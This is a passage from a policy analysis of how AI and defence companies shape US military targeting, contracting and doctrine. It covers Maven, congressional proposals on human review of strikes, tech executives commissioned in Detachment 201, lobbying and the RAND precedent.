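The contracts would probably not stop this use either. The model does not "independently direct" a weapon, so OpenAI's clause does not apply. Google's clause mentions target selection, but the department can argue that the officer provides the oversight. The rules on inherently governmental functions also let contractors develop options that an official can override.

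CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that connects the steps from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system, which would require platforms like Maven to meet the standards for weapons. Such a rule would be hard to limit, because weather forecasts and fuel records also affect which targets a command attacks. A narrower rule could cover software that ranks or removes targets, or recommends a weapon to use against one. Defenders of the present arrangement can say that review by military lawyers and the rules of engagement already apply to every strike, but those safeguards also applied at Minab, where officers worked from an outdated record.

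### What Congress has passed and proposed

Congress has so far legislated mostly about how the Pentagon buys and assesses AI. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 required the department to develop a standard framework for assessing the models it uses, with guidelines for buying future ones. The framework could help officials find out what a model does, but it does not specify how much a person must do before the military uses force. In April 2026 Axios reported that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI.

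The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a more ambitious text in June as part of the defence authorisation bill for 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) traces most of the text to a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. The text also draws on proposals from Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that he aimed to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

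The text would write into law the existing policy requirements for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the senior review. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The text would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets.

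The record-keeping rule could do the most to reveal suppliers' influence, for instance in a dispute like the one over Maven's part in the Minab strike. Suppliers such as Palantir might object that the "logic" is a trade secret, so the final text would need to specify how much detail officials and congressional committees could see. It would also need to specify whether the rule covers programs that only recommend targets.

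The committee assigned the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to check these systems in realistic conditions. The office had already lost about half its staff in 2025, and the Pentagon's latest request would cut its budget by two-thirds. A legal duty to test will achieve little if the office has too few people to carry it out.

The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems and AI. The House committee's version is shorter. It would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same subjects when it updates its own directive, but leaves more of the decisions to the department. In July, Liang said it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would reach final passage.

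Meanwhile the Pentagon has continued to expand its use of autonomous weapons. Officials plan to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027, according to an internal memorandum of 30 November reported by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They intend to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December. If Congress does not legislate, they wrote, the secretary can delegate the authority he already has.

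### A legal minimum of human involvement

A statute on human involvement would bind every supplier and every secretary, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. It would also give elected legislators a decision that Anthropic tried to make by contract. The simplest version would set a minimum time for reviewing each target.

Such a rule would not take many people. If Congress required ten minutes per target, the average of about 430 targets a day in the Iran war's first month would have taken about 72 hours of work a day, or six people on 12-hour shifts. The first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 167 hours, or 14 people, and staffs could have done much of that work before the war started.

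Lost opportunities could be a much bigger drawback. A mobile missile launcher may fire and drive away in less than ten minutes, and a crew defending a ship against incoming missiles has far less time. Congress would have to make exceptions for such cases, and commanders under pressure would be tempted to use them widely. A reviewer can also spend ten minutes on a wrong record and still approve it.

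Congress would probably do better to regulate what the reviewer can see and do. A law could require the screen to show when someone last verified each record, and the system to log what it recommended and who approved it. Congress has clear authority to make rules like these about equipment and reporting. A rule about how long officers must spend reviewing a strike comes closer to directing operations, and a president would probably resist it as interference with his powers as commander in chief.

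The department's main objection is that fixed rules go out of date while rivals face no such limits. But Congress passes a defence bill every year, so it could correct a mistake about as often as the Pentagon must review its own directive under Trump's instructions.

### Public ownership of data and models that can be replaced

Hegseth's January memorandum already contains one of the reformers' main ideas. He ordered programme managers to make suppliers provide modular interfaces, through which programs exchange data, and document them well enough for another company to connect its product "without prime contractor support". Defense One (2026) reported that many see such open systems as an advantage for start-ups.

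If the government owns the data and controls the interfaces, it can credibly threaten to leave a supplier, which in Feaver's model increases the penalty the supplier faces for departing from instructions. But a company that makes money from being hard to replace will charge more for these rights or move its most valuable features into the parts it can keep closed. The government also cannot tell from the interfaces how a platform weighs different pieces of evidence or, as Kamien warned, what its categories mean.

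In a June memorandum, Trump asked agencies to quickly bring in the most advanced models from several companies. When Google signed its deal, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, also said that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority. Claude was difficult to remove during a war, which shows the risk of such dependence.

Suppliers' models differ widely in what they refuse and recommend, so each replacement needs new tests, and the 30-day target leaves little time for them. If four suppliers each release four models a year and the military uses them for 20 kinds of task, testers face 320 combinations of model and task a year, more than one for every working day. The Pentagon could approve fewer models or skip low-risk tasks, but it would give up some of the speed Hegseth demanded. Keeping a second model ready also means paying for two, and the department would still depend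 on Palantir's platform.

Competition between suppliers does not limit what the government may do. If every company has accepted "any lawful use", officials can choose the best product at the best price, but all the products come with much the same permission.

### Rebuilding expertise inside government

The other reforms all need government staff who can read a log, test a model and recognise when a supplier's explanation is incomplete. Hegseth told the armed services to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists, and to submit plans for retaining those they hire. Trump's memorandum adds training for military and intelligence staff, common methods for testing models, and a reserve of outside experts for agencies to call on.

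This need not cost much relative to the defence budget. If 200 engineers cost $400,000 each a year in pay and overheads, the total would be $80 million a year, about 3.5 per cent of the $2.3 billion the Pentagon requested for the Maven Smart System and its companion platform in 2027.

Recruiting specialists is harder than budgeting for them. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center struggled to compete with private employers in the 2010s, and AI companies have since become much richer. Specialists who stay in government for long may also lose touch with a field that changes every few months. Outside reservists would bring current knowledge, but some would work for the companies whose products they were assessing.

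In-house expertise also does not guarantee restraint, as the officers' accounts of Lavender suggest. The engineers who build or run a system should therefore not be the only people who test it. The United States already has an independent testing office for weapons, and restoring its staff would probably be quicker than creating a new body. This seems the best proposal to start with, because without capable testers officials cannot tell whether a supplier has met the requirements set by the others.

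### China's power over its suppliers

China's leaders face much less risk that a company will openly refuse them. The armed forces answer to the Communist Party, an arrangement closer to what Huntington called subjective control, and a 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. The party can also put pressure on companies through regulators and the party committees inside many firms. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the Anthropic dispute as a sign that Washington, too, will not accept suppliers with "red lines" of their own. The party's power largely prevents suppliers from withdrawing service or setting their own terms. It does not help officials understand models that the engineers themselves cannot fully explain, and it may make this harder, because companies that fear punishment have a reason to hide defects. China also has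 no independent press, courts or legislature to find out what suppliers concealed or what the party ordered them to do.

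## Company executives in uniform and the writing of doctrine

Rules on contracts and testing take effect only after the military has decided what it needs. Suppliers can influence that decision too, and since June 2025 a few technology executives have advised the Army as officers.

### Detachment 201

On 13 June 2025 the Army swore in four executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201, also known as the Executive Innovation Corps. They were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, an adviser to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab and formerly OpenAI's chief research officer. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025), they would serve part-time as senior advisers on targeted projects.

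The Army had not yet picked the projects. When a reporter asked about them some weeks later, an official replied, "There isn't an answer yet" (Defense One, *'Innovation Corps' tech execs are in training, but don't have assignments yet*, 2025).

Members do not report to a local unit as most reservists do. Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026) describes an eight-year contract that requires at least 112 hours of service a year, about 5 per cent of a full-time job. New members can take part of the standard six-week officer course online, but they must pass fitness tests and qualify with a weapon. Of the three who joined in June 2026, one came from the internet company Cloudflare, one came from the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and one was a former leader of AI research at Facebook. At the time, the Army was still reviewing their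 financial disclosures and had not given them any work.

Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, gave the fullest account of the first group's work in a January interview quoted in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). He said its members had helped plan how to place software developers in fighting units, studied how to make munitions faster, and applied ideas from self-driving cars to flying and seagoing robots. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) adds that they influenced "foundational strategies for autonomous systems and counter-drone technologies". The Army did not say who gave which advice or what changed as a result.

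### What recusal covers

An Army spokesman told DefenseScoop that members must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests. They file a financial disclosure form, take annual ethics training and may not help choose vendors. Army lawyers review each task before a member starts it.

Miller gave the example of Sankar, who cannot work on any AI programme as a reservist and has instead helped the Army manage talent. This strict rule answers much of the criticism in his case. It is less clear how the rule applied to the strategies for autonomous systems, because all four of the first members came from companies that develop AI. The lawyers may have judged that a broad strategy did not affect any one company enough for the rule to apply.

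Broad advice can still be worth a great deal to an adviser's employer. Suppose the Army spends $1 billion a year on AI software and buys 30 per cent of it from one company. If an executive from that company persuades the Army to double its spending, and the company keeps its share, its sales to the Army rise by $300 million a year without the executive seeing a contract or recommending a product. Toh and Ayoub similarly argue that the executives' input could increase the use of their companies' technology even if they stay out of contracting.

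Outsiders cannot easily check whether recusal works, because the disclosure form is confidential, unlike the ones senior political appointees file. On 1 July 2025, Democracy Defenders Fund, an advocacy group, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the appointments. According to MeriTalk, the group found information on executive pay at Palantir and Meta in their statements to shareholders, but none for OpenAI or Thinking Machines. In Feaver's terms, the Army's lawyers patrol, but journalists who might raise the alarm lack the information to do so.

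### Why the Army wanted them in uniform

The executives could have given the same advice as civilian consultants. Miller explained that they wanted to serve, and that soldiers respond differently to someone in uniform who shares their conditions and can deploy with them. Another argument, which Miller did not make, is that putting them in uniform strengthens civilian control, because a reservist on duty has to obey orders and is subject to military law, while a consultant can resign.

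Some officers found the executives' rank of lieutenant colonel insulting. Tom Arnhold, a retired colonel in the Kansas Army National Guard, wrote in the Miami Herald article *The Army just turned 4 Big Tech execs into instant officers* that officers usually take about 16 years to reach that rank. He compared the appointments to the British Army's old practice of selling commissions, and wanted to limit direct commissions to captain. Congress authorised direct commissions up to colonel in its 2019 defence act. Arnhold acknowledged that the film director John Ford and the bandleader Glenn Miller received direct commissions during the Second World War, when most of the country had mobilised.

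Advisers who serve 112 hours a year and command nobody are unlikely to do much damage to the promotion system, though morale is a real concern. Shannon French, a military ethicist at Case Western Reserve University, raised the more serious objection that the appointments respond less to military needs than to "the tremendous AI hype" that the executives' own companies produced. If she is right, recusal comes too late, because the companies had already helped persuade the Army that it needed this kind of advice.

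Commissioning executives also fits poorly with Huntington's rule that officers stay out of politics. Sankar has campaigned for years to change how the Pentagon buys technology. In 2026, after he was commissioned, he co-published *Mobilize*, a book calling for more speed and deregulation. Part-time officers have more freedom to speak than full-time ones, and nothing suggests that he broke a rule. But a reader could reasonably wonder whether he was arguing as a lieutenant colonel or as a Palantir executive.

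### Boards, appointees and investors

Advisory boards are an older route. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, who also chaired the Defense Innovation Board. Toh and Ayoub report that Congress wrote more than 100 of the commission's recommendations into law in 2021. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* reports that critics objected to Schmidt urging more spending on military AI while his venture capital firm invested in AI start-ups. The commission's proposals did, however, go to a public vote in Congress, unlike a reservist's advice to a general.

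The Pentagon appointed 15 members to its Defense Policy Board in the summer of 2026. They include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in defence companies, and Theo Wold of Palantir.

Other people move between full-time jobs in government and at the companies. Christian Brose was staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee and is now chief strategy officer at the drone maker Anduril. Michael Obadal served nearly three decades in the Army, worked at Anduril for two and a half years, and in September 2025 became under secretary of the Army, responsible for its business operations and acquisition strategy.

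Obadal's public disclosure listed between $250,000 and $500,000 of vested Anduril stock and unvested stock in the same range. He told senators that he would keep the vested shares, which he could not readily sell because Anduril is private, and follow an agreement with the Office of Government Ethics (Breaking Defense, 2025). Toh and Ayoub write that Obadal will forfeit his remaining stock, which probably means the unvested shares. He also agreed to stay out of most matters affecting Anduril. NOTUS's *An Army Under Secretary Purchased Stock in a Major Defense Contractor* later reported that he had bought shares in SpaceX. The Army replied that he had complied with every ethics rule and had not dealt with SpaceX.

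The same conflict can arise among more senior officials. Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg, who ordered Maven's move to permanent funding, co-founded the investment firm Cerberus. When he joined the department, he agreed to transfer his holdings to trusts for his adult children. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat, objected in a letter that this kept the money in his family, and that he had extended a contract under which Cerberus provides services to him. His ethics agreement limits which matters he may take part in.

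Experience in industry can also help civilians control the military. An official who has built software is harder for a general or a salesman to mislead. A ban on appointees from industry would leave the department with fewer people who can judge the products. However, an official who must stay out of every decision about his former company cannot use that knowledge where it would help most.

### Lobbying and campaign money

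According to Toh and Ayoub, Palantir spent $4.4 million on lobbying in 2025, about twice what it spent in 2020, and Anduril spent $1.7 million, about three times its 2020 total. Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million and RTX, formerly Raytheon, $10.6 million, slightly less than before. But the established companies also sell far more. Palantir spent about $4.90 on lobbying for every $1,000 of its 2025 defence revenue, and Lockheed about 15 cents. Palantir's total includes lobbying about its business with other agencies, which explains part of the gap.

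The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists instead counted defence lobbying by nine AI companies, which grew from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Its comparison with the five largest contractors is less reliable. It puts their spending on influence in the hundreds of millions, but if all five spent as much on lobbying as Lockheed and RTX, the total would be about $56 million a year. The larger figure therefore probably covers several years or includes other kinds of spending.

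The same nine companies and their employees also gave about 60 per cent more campaign money in 2024 than in 2022 to the members of Congress who oversee the Pentagon. Investors including Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, set up a political fund in August 2025 to oppose candidates who want to slow the deployment of AI. They modelled it on a cryptocurrency fund that spent heavily against Senator Sherrod Brown, who lost his seat in 2024. Legislators may take his defeat as a warning, though it had other causes too. OpenAI employees are backing a rival committee that supports stricter regulation.

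Jobs may influence Congress more than donations do. Anduril has opened factories in Mississippi and Georgia and announced plans for Ohio and Rhode Island. Members of Congress defended the A-10 aircraft partly because of bases in their districts, and they may come to defend a drone in the same way.

### From company writing to official policy

Companies sometimes write military doctrine. Military Professional Resources Inc., a private military company, produced the Army's field manual on the use of contractors from 1997, and one of its employees was the main author of the latest edition (Center for Public Integrity). The company also held contracts in Iraq worth $2.6 million. The U.S. Army's *Contractors on the Battlefield* (2003), published shortly before the invasion, has a section headed "Contractors as a Force-Multiplier". A serving officer might have chosen the same heading, and the Army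 approved the text, but officers who relied on it were reading a contractor's views, published under the Army's name.

Colonel Matthew Moten, a historian at West Point, considered the army's reliance on contractors to write doctrine a danger to the profession. In *The Army Officers' Professional Ethic* (2010), he wrote, "An army that relies on contractors for its doctrine is farming out its thinking." In the same passage, which HuffPost reprinted, he accepted that companies should build complex weapons under proper oversight, but he worried that an army that buys its ideas loses the ability to train people who can produce them.

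It is harder to tell who influenced whom in acquisition policy. In October 2024 Sankar published *The Defense Reformation*, an essay calling for speed and deregulation. In November 2025 Hegseth announced changes in the same direction, saying the department would accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce risk in operations. He had already made "other transactions" one of the preferred ways to buy software. These agreements are exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules, including laws that promote competition and require certified cost data. Sankar, Andreessen's firm and Schmidt had all recommended using these agreements more widely.

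Officials had wanted similar changes long before. Donald Rumsfeld complained in September 2001 that regulation was driving businesses away, and Ashton Carter went to Stanford in 2015 to win companies back. Congress let the Pentagon turn a successful prototype agreement directly into a production contract, and Lauren Dailey, an Army acquisition officer, spotted how useful the provision could be. The Pentagon signed about 1,700 of these agreements in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024. The companies probably strengthened an existing movement rather than starting it.

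They may have more influence over what counts as success. Elke Schwarz, who studies military AI at Queen Mary University of London, argues that the Pentagon has adopted venture capital's preference for speed, scale and risk. Officials who judge programmes that way will tend to favour the companies whose habits set the standard. The Pentagon sends Congress a yearly list of the agreements but does not publish it. In 2021 and 2022 its inspector general found that the department did not know how many it had. Frank Kendall, who ran acquisition under Obama and encouraged some use of the agreements, sees "a potential for abuse".

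### Eisenhower's warning and the RAND precedent

President Dwight Eisenhower, a retired five-star general, described a similar problem in his farewell address of January 1961. The United States had acquired a large permanent arms industry alongside a large permanent military, and he warned against the influence of this "military-industrial complex", whether or not anyone sought that influence. His warning therefore covers well-meaning advisers as well as self-interested ones. He also warned that public policy could become captive to a scientific and technological elite. He treated these as separate dangers, but a company that builds a targeting platform and advises on strategy could present both.

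RAND shows that outside experts can have considerable influence without selling weapons. It began in 1946 as a project inside Douglas Aircraft and became an independent nonprofit in 1948, partly because a manufacturer advising its own customer had a conflict of interest.

In the early 1950s the Air Force asked RAND for help in choosing overseas bomber bases. Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues calculated that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy much of the force on the ground at such bases. They recommended instead keeping the bombers in the United States and using foreign bases mainly for refuelling, which the Air Force largely accepted. Wohlstetter's underlying idea, that deterrence depends on forces able to survive a first strike, became central to American nuclear strategy. After 1961 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara hired RAND economists, including Charles Hitch and Alain Enthoven,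 whose analyses helped him overrule the services on weapons they wanted.

Unelected experts thus changed what the military thought it needed, often in secret, as Sankar and his colleagues might. RAND also had a financial interest, since it depended on Air Force money. But it did not make bombers, so its advice about where to keep them earned it no sales. RAND moved its programming work for SAGE into a separate organisation when that work grew too large.

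Unlike RAND, a supplier that also runs the system earns money if the customer accepts its definition of the problem, and it holds much of the evidence on whether its solution worked. McNamara could give a RAND study to another analyst, who could change an assumption and recalculate, but an official who doubts advice based on Maven's performance may need Palantir's help to check it.

### Whether the officer corps keeps its autonomy

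Huntington excluded technical specialists from the military profession, even if they held a commission, because people outside the armed forces had the same skills. Schaub and Franke (2010), in *Contractors as Military Professionals*, explain that he counted only experts in combat and command as professional officers. By that test, the members of Detachment 201, like Army accountants, hold military rank but do not belong to the profession.

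The distinction between officers and specialists worked because specialists supported decisions about violence without making them. Software that ranks targets does part of that decision-making. If officers can no longer explain why one target ranks above another, their expertise has shrunk to approving the list. This weakens their claim to autonomy, which depends on that expertise. A secretary of defense who asks a general for independent advice may then unknowingly receive the supplier's view.

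The usual reply is that professions have always learned from industry. Armies adopted aircraft, radios and trucks from companies, and doctors prescribe drugs they did not invent. The U.S. Army also commissions doctors, lawyers and chaplains directly, because it cannot train them all. The exchange goes both ways, since Pentagon research money helped create the internet and the technology behind Google's search engine. Refusing outside knowledge would probably make officers less competent and no more independent.

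This reply is right that professionals can rely on knowledge they did not produce, but it leaves out how they judge that knowledge. A doctor does not invent the drugs she prescribes, but she can read trials run by people who do not sell them, and she can switch to another drug. Officers keep their autonomy if they can do the same, which requires independent tests, competing products and colleagues who understand the technology. The Army has taken some steps in that direction. In Operation Jailbreak, it asked companies to hack into each other's autonomous systems so that the machines could communicate (Ceder 2026, *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy*). Company staff did the work, but the Army set a goal that makes each supplier easier to replace.

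The Army has also opened direct commissions to technologists with three to five years' experience, who join as lieutenants and captains and can serve in operational units. They attract less attention than the executives but may do more for the military profession, because they can learn how units fight and become officers who can challenge a supplier's claims. They may not stay, since the suppliers will want to hire them too.
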